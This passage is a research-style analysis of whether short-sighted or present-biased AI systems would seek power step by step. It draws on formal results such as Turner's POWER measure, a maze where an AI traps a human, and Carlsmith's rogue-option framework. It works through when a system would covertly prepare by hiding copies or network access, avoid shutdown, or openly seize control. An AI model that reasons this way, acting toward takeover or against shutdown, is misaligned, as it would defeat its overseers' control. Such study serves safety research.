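### Placing rewards along the way

People who want a present-biased agent to finish a long project face a practical version of this problem. In *Motivating Time-Inconsistent Agents*, Albers and Kraft (2016) study it by adding intermediate rewards to Kleinberg and Oren's task graphs. They find that a reward can move an agent forward even if the agent never collects it.

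In their example, a girl with β = 1/3 can earn 10 by washing the family car, which takes effort worth 1, and then cleaning her room, which takes effort worth 6. At the start, the total effort feels like 1 + 6/3 = 3 and the reward feels like 10/3 = 3.33, so she washes the car. Once that is done, cleaning the room feels like 6 and the reward still feels like 3.33, so she stops. The family gets a clean car for nothing, whereas it would have had to offer her at least 3 to wash the car alone.

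This trick can work repeatedly. A simplified version of a construction from their proof uses a staircase on which climbing each floor takes 0.4 units of effort. Every floor has a prize worth 1.9, and fetching it takes 1 unit of effort. A naive agent with β = 1/2 won't fetch the prize on its own floor, because the effort of 1 outweighs a reward that feels like 0.95. But the prize on the next floor seems worth getting, because the effort feels like 0.4 + 1/2 = 0.9, which is less than 0.95. So the agent climbs one floor, loses interest in the prize there and starts climbing to the next. After 20 floors, it has used 8 units of effort and collected nothing.

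Each of these steps is a loss when the agent takes it, yet the agent keeps climbing. Non-negative step payoffs therefore guarantee that an agent won't stop, but some naive agents might continue without them. Such a system could pursue power at a loss because the benefits always seemed to be one step ahead. A sophisticated agent would foresee that it wouldn't collect the prizes, so it would stay on the ground floor.

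But rewards don't prevent every lapse. In another of Albers and Kraft's examples, washing the car takes effort of 1/50 on the first day, 2/50 on the second and so on, while waiting takes none. With β = 1/3, the girl always prefers to wash it tomorrow. If she has 60 days, she waits until the last one, and the family has to pay at least 3.6 wherever it places the rewards. A deadline on day 16 would get the car washed for a reward of 1.

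Working out where to put the rewards is also hard. Albers and Kraft prove that deciding whether any placement within a given budget will get the agent to its goal is NP-complete for every β strictly between 0 and 1. No known algorithm solves all such problems efficiently, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Finding a placement that needs even close to the smallest possible budget is hard in the same sense. One difficulty is that a reward that draws the agent past one point may tempt it off the route at another.

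The problem is easy at the two extremes. When β = 1, a single reward at the goal is enough if it covers the total effort. When β = 0, rewards make no difference, because the agent treats them all as future and gives the future no weight, so it takes only steps that require no effort. A completely myopic agent can therefore take every step on a path or none of them, depending on whether the payoffs arrive during each step or just after it.

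Someone could also guide the agent by changing the available steps. In *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent*, Belova, Dementiev and colleagues (2026) give the example of an engineer with β = 1/2 who will receive 36 for finishing a project. The reward feels like 18. His team lead wants him to include a thorough evaluation, but at the start the routes that include it feel like 20 units of effort, so he would quit if they were his only options. She removes a shortcut that skips the evaluation and adds a small linking task that takes 1 unit of effort.

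The engineer sets off on a different route that feels like 18. After the first task, which takes 10 units of effort, he compares two ways to finish. The remaining tasks on his planned route feel like 8 + 8/2 = 12, while the linking task followed by the evaluation route feels like 1 + (10 + 10)/2 = 11. He switches and finishes the project with the evaluation included. At the start, the full route he took would have felt like 20.5, so he would have refused it. A series of steps that each seem acceptable can lead a present-biased agent to an outcome it would have refused at the start.

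Finding such changes is hard too. *How to Guide a Present-Biased Agent Through Prescribed Tasks?* (Belova, Dementiev and colleagues, 2024) proves that choosing which tasks to delete is hard even if the agent has to complete only one particular task. The 2026 paper finds that the problem is still hard when both additions and deletions are allowed, even on graphs that are almost as simple as trees. But there is an efficient method for tree-like graphs if the possible routes to the goal have only a few different total costs.

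These results concern people who choose rewards or tasks on purpose. Nobody has arranged the world so that every step towards control is rewarded, and since that is hard to do deliberately, there is reason not to assume it has happened by accident. But this isn't strong evidence against the stepwise argument, because if power is useful almost everywhere, the rewards already exist and nobody has to work out how to arrange them. Customers and developers may also supply some of these rewards by giving more work and wider access to AI systems that perform well.

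### Lending foresight to a short-sighted agent

Designers of reinforcement learning systems often add intermediate rewards, because an agent that receives a reward only at the end of a long task may never discover how to earn it. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed how to do this without changing which behaviour is best, using a method called potential-based reward shaping. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the agent's reward for moving from s to s′.

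Over a whole path, these added rewards cancel out except at the start and end. The agent gains a state's potential when it enters and loses the same amount, after discounting, when it leaves. If all finished states have a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(start) whichever route the agent takes, so the best route doesn't change.

If the potential of each state equals its true long-run value, the agent doesn't need to look ahead. The earlier task gives rewards of −1 for the first step, −4 for the second and 7 at the end, with γ = 1. The start is therefore worth 7 − 5 = 2, the midpoint is worth 7 − 4 = 3, and finishing or quitting leaves a value of zero. With shaping, the first step gives −1 + (3 − 2) = 0, while quitting gives −2. The second step gives −4 + 7 + (0 − 3) = 0, while quitting gives −3. An agent that counts the full shaped reward for its current step and gives no weight to the future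 takes both steps.

The agent needs no foresight because the designer has supplied it. A training method called MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) works in roughly the same way. David Lindner, one of its developers, explains on the podcast AXRP (2025) that at each step the AI system maximises the sum of an ordinary reward and an approval reward. The ordinary reward is often zero until the task produces a result, and the approval reward mostly reflects the long-term impact of the current action. This is meant to keep the system from learning harmful multi-step plans, since it gains nothing now from a reward it could exploit later. Lindner adds that the method doesn't prevent all bad behaviour, even within a single step.

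Approval could either create or remove the immediate rewards that the stepwise argument needs. If overseers approve of actions that will be useful later, they may approve of wider access and more resources, and a myopic system will then acquire both. If they recognise a step as dangerous and disapprove strongly enough, its immediate reward becomes negative, and the system won't count later gains that might outweigh it. A lot therefore depends on whether overseers can recognise a dangerous step when it also looks useful.

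Whether an agent that follows approval scores one step at a time would seek power depends on what the overseers approve of. Any set of approval scores M(s, a), for taking action a in state s, matches the long-run values of some reward function. That reward is M(s, a) minus γ times the expected best score in the next state. The agent therefore behaves like a far-sighted agent with that reward.

Outside training, a step's immediate payoff needn't match its long-run value. Suppose a myopic agent can either do a job that is worth 3 now and leads nowhere, or obtain a permission that is worth 1 now and makes many later gains possible. It takes the job, because the permission's step payoff relative to the job is −2. A completely myopic agent will reach control only if each step toward it has the highest immediate payoff available at the time.

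## What formal models say about power at short horizons

The stepwise argument assumes that power is useful over ten minutes as well as over ten years. Researchers can check this in small artificial worlds by calculating how much an agent stands to gain from each position at each discount factor. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) introduced a measure for this purpose, called POWER, in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

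### What POWER measures

Their worlds have a finite number of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, which moves it to another state or leaves it where it is, and a reward function R gives every state a number. The POWER of a state s at discount factor γ is:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over reward functions R of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*(s, γ) is the maximum total discounted reward that an agent with reward function R can collect starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent gets that reward for being in s, whatever it does next. The remaining rewards start one period later, and dividing by γ removes that period's discount. Multiplying by 1 − γ turns the total into a weighted average per period, which stops it from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. The formula averages over reward functions because power, in this sense, means being able to achieve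 many different goals.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in a dead end has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can settle permanently in either of two states has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. Neither figure depends on γ, so an agent's POWER needn't shrink as it becomes more impatient.

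What does shrink is how much the agent cares about it. Rearranging the formula gives the average value of arriving in a state:

Average value of s = average of R(s) + γ/(1 − γ) × POWER(s, γ)

The weight on POWER is 1/9 when γ = 0.1, 1 when γ = 0.5 and 99 when γ = 0.99. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proves that with independent rewards like these, POWER is at least the average reward, here 1/2, and less than 1. So the extra POWER of the best position over the worst is worth, on average, less than 0.06 to an agent with γ = 0.1, but could be worth almost 50 to an agent with γ = 0.99.

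### More options at every discount factor

Suppose an agent can enter a building by one of two doors. The left door opens into a lobby that leads to one office, and the right door opens into a lobby that leads to two. The agent stays for good in whichever office it enters. The right side has a counterpart to everything the agent can do on the left, plus one more option.

For choices like this, Turner and colleagues prove that keeping more options open tends to be optimal and to give the agent more POWER, at every discount factor from 0 to 1. Here "tends to" means that if any reward function's numbers are shuffled among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the right door as favour the left.

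The proof pairs each reward function that makes the left door better with one that makes the right door better. The second function comes from swapping the rewards of the two lobbies, and swapping the reward of the left office with that of one office on the right. The right side then offers everything that made the left side better, and the left side offers nothing that the right side didn't offer before, so the right door is now better for any value of γ.

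But the theorem allows ties, which matter for very impatient agents. An agent with γ = 0 considers only the lobbies' rewards, and each lobby is equally likely to have the higher one, so the agent is as likely to go left as right. The strict version of the theorem, which rules out ties, covers only discount factors strictly between 0 and 1.

Even then the tendency can be very weak. In a similar example from Turner's thesis, the agent can settle in one office immediately or enter a lobby that leads to two others. With the same random rewards as before, settling immediately is best with probability (3 − γ)/6, and entering the lobby is best with probability (3 + γ)/6. The lobby has POWER 2/3 and the single office has 1/2. Multiplying the difference by γ/(1 − γ) gives the average value of the extra POWER.

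| Discount factor γ | Chance that the lobby is the better choice | Average worth of its extra POWER |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 51.7% | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 58.3% | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 65.0% | 1.5 |
| 0.99 | 66.5% | 16.5 |

Power is therefore worth something at every horizon beyond the very next step, but to a steep discounter it may be worth very little. An agent with γ = 0.1 would choose the lobby if the immediate rewards were equal, yet a difference of more than 0.02 in those rewards would usually outweigh the extra option. (And preferring two offices to one is a long way from seeking catastrophic power, a distinction Thorstad draws.)

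These models may understate how attractive power is to impatient agents. They assign rewards at random, so a state with more options is no more rewarding in itself than any other. In practice, having more computing capacity or money often brings immediate rewards.

### Results that need patience

The theorem that holds for every discount factor requires the two sets of options to match closely, including in when the agent reaches them. If a long corridor separated the right-hand lobby from its offices, the agent would reach the left office sooner and the theorem would no longer apply.

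Turner and colleagues get broader results for γ = 1, where the agent maximises its average reward per step over an unlimited future. The length of the corridor then no longer matters, but the number of different places the agent can end up in does. They prove that most reward functions favour larger sets of these long-run outcomes. Shutdown leads to only one, so such agents tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, for example, moving into a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of others.

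They conjecture from these results that patient optimal agents, those with γ close to 1, tend to accumulate resources at the expense of any other agents around them. This is the closest their work comes to describing a power grab, but they haven't proved it, and they say they don't yet formally understand when seeking POWER takes power away from others.

Another of their results suggests why patience might matter so much. With rewards between 0 and 1, if an agent can move back and forth between two states in a single step, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ. Multiplying by γ/(1 − γ) gives a difference in value of at most γ, which is less than one period's maximum reward however patient the agent is. The difference is this small because an agent that passes up a reversible step can take it a period later. A large premium on power must therefore come from steps that are slow or impossible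 to reverse, such as being shut down or shutting someone else out, and an agent that discounts steeply gives little weight to how long their effects last.

### Short-term and long-term POWER

Impatience also changes which states have the most POWER. Turner shows that a state's POWER depends only on how many states the agent can move to next if γ = 0, rewards are independent and actions have predictable results. With the random rewards used above, n next states give a POWER of n/(n + 1). The agent gains the most POWER by moving to the state with the most possible next states, even if all of them are dead ends.

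Suppose an AI system can get one of two passes. The first offers a choice of three temporary permissions. Each permission lasts one period, and all three then leave the system permanently in the same restricted account. The second pass offers a choice of two permanent permissions. The temporary pass has a POWER of 3/4 − γ/4, and the permanent pass has a POWER of 2/3. The temporary pass has more POWER than the permanent one when γ is below 1/3 and less when γ is above 1/3. At γ = 0.9, the temporary pass has a POWER of 0.525, compared with 0.667 for the permanent pass.

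Turner gives an example of the same kind and suggests that greedier agents might tend to gather short-term POWER, while very patient ones gather long-term POWER. He also proves that in any finite world the ranking of states by POWER stops changing once the discount factor γ is high enough. This threshold varies between worlds, so no single value of γ separates agents that value lasting power from those that don't.

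At γ = 1, an agent that can stay where it is cannot gain POWER by moving. Delay does not reduce the value of future rewards, so a position the agent can certainly reach later counts as much as one it already holds. If every state can be reached from every other, they all have the same POWER. POWER then reflects only the options an agent could lose for good, and the agent has a reason to hurry only if someone or something might take those options away.

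A move that leads to more POWER isn't always more likely to be optimal, either. In another of Turner's examples, one move leads to more POWER than the other at every γ above 0. But at γ = 0.12, when rewards are more often high than low, there is about a 91% chance that the best path starts with the other move. Turner and colleagues give a similar case at γ = 1, where one move leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the move with less POWER is optimal for two thirds of reward functions. This can happen because POWER averages how much agents with different goals could gain, so a few agents that gain a lot can raise the average even when most agents would do better with the other move.

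### One agent in a maze

Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, calculated POWER in a maze on a 7 × 7 grid with 31 open cells. The agent can stay put or move to a neighbouring open cell, and each cell has a random reward between 0 and 1.

At γ = 0.01, POWER is highest at junctions, lower in corridors and lowest at dead ends, and it is roughly the same at every junction. This is close to what the formula for γ = 0 predicts. An agent at a dead end can stay or leave, so the formula gives a POWER of 2/3. In a corridor the agent has three choices, which gives 3/4, and at a junction of three paths it has four, which gives 4/5.

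At γ = 0.99, POWER is concentrated in a few cells near the centre of the whole maze. Two junctions with the same number of exits can differ a lot. From one, the far corner is at least 10 steps away, while from the other, every cell is within 7 steps. At γ = 0.01, rewards that far away count for almost nothing, so the two junctions are about equally good.

A short-sighted agent therefore has a reason to leave a dead end for a junction, but little reason to prefer a junction in the middle of the maze to one near the edge. If controlling the maze depended on holding the centre, the agent might reach the centre by accident while moving between junctions, or it might settle at the first good junction it found.

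### A human and an AI in the same maze

Harris and simonsdsuo then put two agents in the maze, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI. They first trained the human agent for many randomly chosen reward functions and froze its learned behaviour. They then trained the AI agent against this fixed behaviour, because they assumed a powerful AI would learn much faster than people. The two agents' rewards were independent, so neither had a built-in reason to help or harm the other.

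They calculated both agents' POWER for every combination of positions and measured the correlation between the two. A correlation of −1 would mean the human's POWER always fell in exact proportion as the AI's rose, while 0 would mean no such overall pattern. They then repeated the calculation without allowing the two agents to occupy the same cell.

| | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can share a cell | −0.54 | −0.32 |
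| Agents cannot share a cell | −0.45 | −0.45 |

The correlation is negative in all four cases, so the agents have conflicting interests in power even though their goals are unrelated. When they can share a cell, the conflict is stronger between short-sighted agents. This counts against the idea that impatience removes conflict over power.

But part of the conflict comes from how the experiment assigns rewards. Each reward depends on both agents' positions, so when the AI moves, it changes the rewards available to the human, even though the two can pass through each other. At a junction the AI has more moves to choose from, and it chooses for its own benefit. In one pair of examples at γ = 0.1, the human's POWER is 0.680 when the AI is in a corridor and 0.653 when the AI is at a junction.

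The rule against sharing a cell reverses that comparison. In the corridor, the AI is next to the human and blocks one of the human's moves. The human's POWER is now 0.640 with the AI in the corridor and 0.651 with it at the junction. Short-sighted agents both lose POWER when they are next to each other, so they share an interest in keeping apart, which weakens the conflict between them.

For far-sighted agents, the same rule makes the conflict worse because it lets the AI trap the human. The maze has a dead-end corridor in its upper right, and the AI can block the way out. At γ = 0.99, the AI's POWER is highest when the human is in that corridor and the AI is close enough to trap the human there. In the case Harris and simonsdsuo examine in detail, the AI is two steps from the blocking position.

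They noticed that signs of this option appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above γ = 0.9. They observed this informally while trying different discount factors and did not show the data. The pattern is plausible because a reward two steps away counts for 0.01 at γ = 0.1 and 0.81 at γ = 0.9, and trapping someone is most useful if the benefit continues for many steps.

The correlations are both −0.45, but they reflect different kinds of power. At γ = 0.1, the agents value local freedom of movement and want to avoid each other. At γ = 0.99, the AI also values being able to confine the human, which is the closest thing in this maze to lasting control. Short-sighted agents value power, but not always the kind that leads to control. A short-sighted AI could still take part in a stepwise power grab if the best junction also blocked the corridor, because it would go there for the exits.

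Harris and simonsdsuo describe their results as existence proofs and say their conclusions are based on anecdotal examples. The frozen human is also a limitation, because a real person who noticed the AI approaching would probably leave the corridor. The correlations give equal weight to every combination of positions, including ones the agents might never choose to enter.

### Random goals and real ones

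Averaging over random rewards is useful if we know nothing about an agent's goals, but developers choose what they reward. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this but add that it may be hard to specify rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Harris and simonsdsuo point out that real rewards are sparser than those in their maze, and that a few are often much larger than the rest. If most places offered no reward, a short-sighted agent would often find no reward within reach, however many exits it had.

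POWER also assumes that the agent always finds the best plan for its goal. Turner and colleagues note that there is a course of action in which you choose the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win the lottery. Trained systems rarely behave optimally, so they may miss some of the options that POWER counts. These results also all use exponential discounting, so they cover steep discounting but not present bias, which could lead an agent to gather options that its later selves waste.

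Tarsney avoids some of these assumptions by leaving out discounted rewards. He treats an agent's power as the range of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible final outcome. If one choice makes available every lottery that another does, and others too, an agent with unknown goals is more likely to take the first. If a choice expands the range in every direction, as extra money or computing capacity might, the agent is almost certain to take it and would accept at least a small risk to do so.

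Real choices are rarely this easy to compare, because gaining one ability usually means giving up another. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. Choice A lets an agent rule out one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. Choice B lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/4 and leaves the other nine at 1/12 each.

An agent that hates one outcome and is indifferent among the rest prefers A, which guarantees avoiding that outcome, to B, which leaves a 1/12 chance of it. An agent that wants one particular outcome and is indifferent among the rest prefers B, which gives it a 1/4 chance instead of 1/9. Which choice gives more power therefore depends on what the agent wants, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of choices by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to do. This is a problem for predicting the early steps of a power grab, because an AI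 system choosing between computing capacity and its operators' trust faces this kind of trade-off.

Greater power also needn't come at anyone's expense. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that they would accept any toppings one of them suggested. Each friend has complete power over the order. Conflict arises when people want different things and won't give way.

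Tarsney's predictions are firmer where absolute power is within reach, because no agent that maximises expected utility would prefer less power to being able to bring about any outcome with certainty. Many would take large risks to get absolute power if they would otherwise have little influence. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive. But the utilities in his model depend only on the final outcome and don't fall with delay, so these predictions don't apply to an agent that discounts the future steeply and is still a long way from absolute power.

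## Whether the path to control contains costly stretches

If every step toward control leaves an agent better off right away, the agent has no reason to stop, however impatient it is. But a real path to control would have to meet that condition at every step, from the first preparations to the moment people find out.

### What a system weighs before going rogue

Carlsmith compares an AI system's best "rogue" option, meaning its best plan for getting power in ways people did not intend, with its best alternative. If the rogue option succeeds, the payoff is the power the system ends up with and the circumstances in which it has to use it. The path to that payoff may include things the system dislikes doing. The system's choice therefore depends on how much it wants the payoff, how much it dislikes the path, how bad failure would be and how satisfied it is with the alternative.

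His example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She has a 50% chance of getting away with about $10 million, but she would then have to leave her normal life and go on the run. She would also have to lie and steal, and the police might catch her. Her alternative is to keep doing her job.

Carlsmith treats the time horizon as a separate condition, so his example of a woman deciding whether to steal doesn't say when the consequences arrive. Adding that timing can reverse her choice. Suppose she has a 50% chance of getting caught, and she values her job at 10, a successful theft at 40, getting caught at −24, and the lying at −2 whether or not she is caught. Without discounting, the theft is worth 20 − 12 − 2 = 6, so she keeps her job. If she gets the money at once but the police take two years to catch her, and she gives half weight to anything two years away, the theft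 is worth 20 − 6 − 2 = 12, so she steals. If the police catch her at once but she can't touch the money for two years, the theft is worth 10 − 12 − 2 = −4, so she keeps her job.

### Preparation and forgone work

Some steps towards control have no immediate use. A system might hide a copy of itself that does no work, or build a way into a network that it won't need for a year. Even if this takes no effort, it takes time the system could have spent on work that earns a reward. The system therefore has to weigh the power grab against the alternative in Carlsmith's framework at every step, not only at the start.

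Suppose a system earns 1 per period from ordinary work. It can instead prepare for n periods, earning h in each, and then earn 2 in every later period. If the system's discount factor is γ, preparing is better when γ^n is greater than (1 − h)/(2 − h). The table gives the γ that the system needs.

| Preparation earns per period | 3 periods | 10 periods | 100 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.993 |
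| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.989 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.976 |
| 1 | any above 0 | any above 0 | any above 0 |

If preparation earns as much as ordinary work, even a very impatient system will prepare for 100 periods. If it earns 10% less, the system will do so only if its discount factor γ is at least 0.976. A long stretch that earns only slightly less than ordinary work can therefore be a serious obstacle.

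Carlsmith suggests people could also make the alternative more satisfying. If ordinary work earned 1.5 instead of 1, a system that earns 0.9 while preparing for 10 periods would need a γ of 0.94 instead of 0.79. This should work especially well on impatient systems, because they get the extra reward straight away.

But a system may be able to prepare while it works. One whose job is to find security flaws learns how to break into networks while earning its usual reward. Someone else might also reward the system for steps that would otherwise mean giving up reward. Carlsmith mentions an exotic scenario, which he doesn't consider central, in which an AI with a very short horizon helps another AI seek power. The first AI helps because it suspects that it is in a simulation and will soon be rewarded or punished depending on whether it does. A patient system could also get such help with more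 ordinary rewards, if it had any to give.

Carlsmith argues that a system with many ways to take over can probably find one that avoids whatever it dislikes doing. It might avoid costly stretches in the same way. Suppose a path has ten steps, each with an independent 90% chance of paying off. The chance that all ten pay off is about 35%, but with ten independent paths, the chance that at least one has no costly step is about 99%. Real paths would share many obstacles, so the actual chance would be lower. A completely myopic system also wouldn't look for such a path.

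### The final open move

At some point the system may have to act openly and risk losing everything. Impatience doesn't always discourage this step, even though it seems to put more at stake than any other.

Suppose a system earns 1 per period. An open move has a 50% chance of success, which would bring it G per period from the next period on. If the move fails, people shut the system down and it earns nothing more. It receives this period's 1 whatever happens. Its future is worth γ/(1 − γ) if it stays put and G/2 times that if it moves. So the system moves if G is greater than 2, for any γ above 0. Present bias makes no difference either, because β reduces the value of both futures by the same factor.

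The discount factor cancels because the system would lose its old income when it gained the new one. If the new income started ten periods later, a system with γ = 0.5 would need a G of more than 2,048, so a long struggle would still deter it. Some kinds of lasting advantage also appeal mainly to patient agents, such as the option of trapping the human in the maze experiment, which seemed to emerge only above γ = 0.9.

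An AI might also gain control without openly seizing it. In the discussion under *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, a commenter who had stressed the downsides and risks of violent or unlawful takeovers conceded that this did not address a peaceful takeover, in which people voluntarily hand over control bit by bit. The AI would then never have to risk everything, though it might still have to forgo other rewards to keep people's trust.

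Carlsmith also considers a system so far ahead of everyone else that any attempt to take control would almost certainly succeed. Such a system could ignore the danger of failure, so even a slight preference for the payoff might be enough to motivate an attempt. Its lead removes the risk from the final move but not the delay.

### When short lookahead is enough

These examples assume particular rewards, but researchers in reinforcement learning have studied more generally how much an agent loses by planning less far ahead than its task requires. They usually model the task as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the agent's current state and action determine how likely each possible next state is.

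In a finite world of this kind, extra patience stops changing the best behaviour once the discount factor reaches a certain threshold. Lefebvre and Durand (2024), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, call this threshold the Blackwell discount factor. In the example of ten unpaid periods of preparation, it is about 0.93, so a system with γ = 0.94 would behave exactly like one with γ = 0.9999.

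Below that point, the loss depends on the structure of the world. Jiang, Singh and Tewari (2016), in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, identify several features that limit it. Lefebvre and Durand restate one of their results, which in slightly different notation is:

Loss ≤ K × d × (Γ − γ) / [(1 − Γ) × (1 − Γ(1 − d))]

Γ is the Blackwell discount factor, and γ is the agent's own discount factor. K is the largest difference in value between any two states for an agent that acts optimally at γ. d measures how much the agent's choice of action can affect the next state, on a scale from 0 to 1. It is 0 if the agent's actions never affect the next state, and 1 if, in some state, there are two actions that can never lead to the same next state.

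If either K or d is zero, the agent loses nothing by being short-sighted. Lefebvre and Durand give the example of a recommender system whose current recommendations don't affect how later ones turn out, so it can safely choose whatever works best now.

In a world that offers a lot of power, by contrast, some positions are worth much more than others and actions determine who gets them, so K and d are both large. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, with Γ = 0.99, γ = 0.5 and d = 1, the formula limits the loss to 49 times K. K can be as high as 2, which gives a limit of 98, and no agent in such a world could lose more than 100. So the theory's guarantee that short-sightedness is harmless applies mainly where there is little power to gain.

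This is only an upper limit. An impatient agent may lose nothing, even in a world with much power to gain, if pursuing near-term rewards happens to require the same actions as pursuing long-term ones. Short horizons can even be an advantage. Lefebvre and Durand study agents that plan with an inaccurate model of the world, learned from limited data, and find support for using shorter horizons, especially when the agent can't observe everything relevant. A far-sighted agent can go badly wrong by trusting its model's distant predictions. A system that understands the world poorly might therefore gain more power by taking what is clearly useful now than by following an elaborate plan.

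### The effective horizon

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, try to explain why learning algorithms master some long tasks and fail at others. Their explanation uses a simple planner that tries every possible sequence of the next k actions m times, each time continuing with random actions until the task ends. The planner takes the first action of the sequence with the highest average total reward, then repeats the process at the next step.

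The effective horizon is roughly the number of steps the planner must search exhaustively to find the best action. More exactly, it is the smallest value of k + log_A(m), where A is the number of available actions and m is the number of repetitions needed for at least a 50% chance of finding the best behaviour. The amount of experience the planner needs grows exponentially with this number rather than with the full length of the task.

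If every optimal action earns a reward immediately and the others earn nothing, the effective horizon is very short and barely depends on the length of the task. If only one complete sequence of actions earns anything, the effective horizon is about as long as the task. With three possible actions at each of 50 steps, an agent acting at random would find that sequence about once in 7 × 10^23 attempts. Likewise, a system that learned only by trial and error would almost never discover a takeover that brought no reward until it was complete, however patient the system was. A system that could reason about the world might work out the plan without trying it.

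To see how common short effective horizons are, Laidlaw and colleagues assembled BRIDGE, a collection of 155 environments with no randomness: 67 Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen games and 33 small grid worlds. They cut some of these environments short to keep the calculations manageable. For each one, they worked out what would happen if an agent always chose the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming it would act randomly after that.

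This was optimal in 104 of the 155 environments. PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, found optimal behaviour within five million steps in 80 of those 104, but in only 15 of the other 51. One extract from the Atari game *Freeway* lasts 50 steps and has an effective horizon of at most 10.2.

Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, then made the environments unpredictable by adding a 25% chance at each step that the agent would repeat its previous action. The same simple rule still achieved at least 95% of the best possible result in more than half of them. Many others needed only a few extra steps of lookahead.

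In these results, a "greedy" agent chooses the action with the highest estimated total reward until the end of the task, and the 2023 analysis of BRIDGE doesn't discount that reward at all. The results therefore don't show that an agent can usually succeed by choosing whatever gives the most immediate reward.

Suppose a task has ten steps and two possible actions at each. The right action earns 1 and the wrong one earns 0. If the agent acts randomly after the first step, it can expect another 4.5, so the right first action is worth 5.5 in total and the wrong one 4.5. Now suppose the agent receives all its rewards at the end. The totals don't change, so the greedy planner still makes the right choice. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan likewise find that delaying all the rewards this way leaves the effective horizon just as short. But an agent with γ = 0 values both actions equally until the last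 step. One with γ = 0.1 values the right first action only a billionth of a unit more than the wrong one, so almost any competing reward would outweigh the difference.

The BRIDGE results are therefore evidence about how easily an agent can find a good long-term path, not about whether an impatient agent would want to follow it. They also come from games, whose designers may have placed rewards to help players progress. If paths to power have a similar structure, a patient system could find them without much planning, but an impatient one would still need the rewards to arrive early to want to follow them.

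### Punishments that arrive late

Like steep exponential discounting, hyperbolic discounting weakens distant punishments. An agent with the discount function 1/(1 + t), for example, would accept an expected loss of 10 four periods later to gain 4 now, because it counts the loss as only 10/5 = 2. For the same gain, it would accept an expected loss of up to 20 after four periods, or up to 44 after ten.

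Present bias has a more limited effect. O'Donoghue and Rabin point out that a person with present bias will take an immediate reward even if it brings a later loss up to 1/β times as large. With β = 1/2 and δ = 1, an agent would accept a later loss of up to 8 for an immediate gain of 4, however long the delay, so it would turn down the offer that the hyperbolic agent accepts.

The hyperbolic agent might not approve of its choice in advance. Two periods before the opportunity arises, it values the gain of 4 at 4/3 = 1.33 and the loss of 10 at 10/7 = 1.43, so it would rather leave the opportunity alone. If it were sophisticated, it might welcome a restriction at that point.

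Shutdown is a weak threat to an impatient system for the same reason. A system that earns 1 per period values its future earnings at 99 if γ = 0.99, but at only 1 if γ = 0.5 and 0.11 if γ = 0.1. A 10% risk of shutdown next period would make the system with γ = 0.99 give up an immediate gain of up to 9.9. The same risk would deter the system with γ = 0.5 only if the gain were below 0.1.

How quickly people respond therefore matters a lot. Carlsmith expects that failure will often mean that people catch the system "in the act" or take away the power it has gained. If that happens in the same period, the expected loss of 10 counts in full and outweighs the gain of 4. If a system gives no weight to anything after its current task, a later penalty doesn't affect its choice unless training on that penalty has changed the system itself.

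### Acting too soon

An impatient system may also grab power before it is ready. O'Donoghue and Rabin illustrate acting too soon with a viewer who has a coupon for one film. Over four Saturdays, the cinema will show in turn a mediocre film worth 3, a good one worth 5, a great one worth 8 and an outstanding one worth 13. The viewer has β = 1/2 and δ = 1, so any film on a later Saturday counts for half its value.

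A viewer without present bias waits for the outstanding film, worth 13. A naive viewer intends to do the same. In week 1 the naive viewer chooses between 3 now and 13/2 = 6.5 later, and in week 2 between 5 and 6.5, so they wait both times. But in week 3 the great film is worth 8 and the outstanding one still only 6.5, so they use the coupon one week too early.

A sophisticated viewer works backwards. They know they would take the 8 in week 3, so in week 2 they would be choosing between 5 now and 8/2 = 4 later, and they would take the 5. In week 1 they are therefore choosing between 3 now and 5/2 = 2.5 later, so they see the mediocre film. They end up with the smallest reward available because they foresee their own lapses.

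This unwinding doesn't require a strong bias. Suppose an AI system has β = 0.9 and one opportunity to seize a prize that grows by 10% a week for 50 weeks. In week 49, waiting another week would be worth 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 times as much as acting at once, so the system would act. A sophisticated system repeats this reasoning for every earlier week, so it seizes the prize in week 1. A naive system keeps comparing the current prize with 0.9 times the final one, so it waits until week 49, when the prize is about 97 times as large as in week 1. The sophisticated system's reasoning requires a known last chance to work backwards from, such as a date on which its developers will replace it.

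The ability to commit would change the outcome. O'Donoghue and Rabin note that the sophisticated viewer would gladly commit in week 1 to seeing one of the two best films, since these are worth 4 and 6.5 at that point and the mediocre film is worth only 3. A sophisticated AI system that could bind its later selves, or rewrite its discount function, might therefore wait for the largest prize instead of making the earliest grab.

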